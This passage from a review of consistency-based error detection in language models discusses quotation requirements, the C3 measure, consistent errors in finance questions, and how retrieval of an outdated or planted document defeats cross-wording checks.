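| Most common answer chosen | 58.2% | 27.0% |
| No supporting quotation required | 44.5% | 24.3% |

Requiring a quotation made by far the largest difference. Checking answers against every wording added only 0.8 and 1.5 points, and using paraphrases added about half a point, not much more than the normal variation between runs. The benefit of cross-checking on MuSiQue is also uncertain, because another single-wording check, which the paper describes in nearly the same terms, scored only 26.8%. The results give stronger support for making a model point to its evidence than for the idea that correct answers are steadier across wordings.

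### Consistency when the surrounding text changes

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, make a broader case that stable answers are credible. They leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Each model answers 30 times without an added sentence and 30 times with one. *Cross-contextual consistency*, or C3, measures how similar the two sets of answers are:

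C3 = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

Suppose a model answers "20 mg" in 27 of 30 tries without the extra sentences and in 18 of 30 with them, and answers "40 mg" the rest of the time. Then 30% of the answers have shifted, and C3 would be 0.7 under a simple distance that counts this share. Wu and colleagues mainly used a more general statistical distance, but found that a simpler one gave much the same results.

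The table compares C3 with agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt and agreement between answers to paraphrases. For each measure, it gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 16 models. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
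| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

C3 did best on all six benchmarks, though only slightly on some. Agreement between paraphrases did worst on all six, even worse than repeating the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning.

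A high score is not trustworthy by itself, even when the scores rank answers well. Few SimpleQA answers were correct to begin with, so when the researchers selected answers by their C3 scores, an average of only about 39% were correct. On the statistics questions, C3 was barely better than guessing, and the researchers found a cluster of questions on which models gave stable wrong answers.

The benchmarks in this study do not supply a passage, so the results concern recall and reasoning. A model that ignored its passage and answered from memory could get a very high C3 score.

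### How many errors are consistent

Inconsistent answers can be a useful warning sign even if most errors are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They made up to ten kinds of change to each question, including paraphrases, distractors and reordered options, with three versions of each kind. For each kind, they scored how well the original answer and the three new ones agreed, from 0 to 1.

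| Agreement score | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were about 8.2 times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones. But because about 90% of the answers were consistent, the consistent ones still included 60% of all the errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

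The proportion was even higher on FinQA, where 271 of the 327 errors (83%) were consistent. Its questions require figures from financial tables, so FinQA is the closest test in this study to answering from a supplied passage.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because the rate of consistent errors hardly changes above a score of 0.6. This is partly because their formula gives a score of 0.59 when three of four multiple-choice answers agree, and the next possible score is 1, so moving the threshold between those values has no effect. More variants of each question would give a finer scale and might expose some of these errors.

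Larger models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 random samples and in its most probable reply. When Qwen and Llama models answered without a passage, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors, because the samples agree by definition.

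Asking a second model could catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But in the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if the models failed independently. Some of that excess may arise because the same questions are hard for both models.

### When every wording leads to the same false evidence

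A second model is less likely to help if the supplied passage is wrong, because both models will read the same text. Suppose the hospital's collection contains an expired torvexine protocol, with a limit of 30 mg for adults with an eGFR below 30, but not the current one. Every wording of the nurse's question leads to the expired page, and the model answers "30 mg" each time.

The system built by Sun and colleagues would give this answer a score close to 1, because the quotation is genuine and supports the answer for every wording. They argue that a sentence's value as evidence should not depend on how the question is worded, but this is just as true of a false sentence. Their hypothesis covers errors that come from irrelevant text and vary with the wording, but not errors that come from a clear, relevant document that is wrong. Because all the wordings share one pool of documents, they can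 all lead to the same false page. *MIRAGE* (2025), which studied false documents placed in a collection, found that rewording the question reduced the false documents' success rate only from about 78% to 75%.

The model in this example would also pass the tests for use of the passage. If someone changed the limit on the expired page to 15 mg, it would answer "15 mg", and if someone removed the page, it would reply that it had no limit to give. The model is using the passage as instructed, so to find the error, someone has to check the page against the hospital's current rules.
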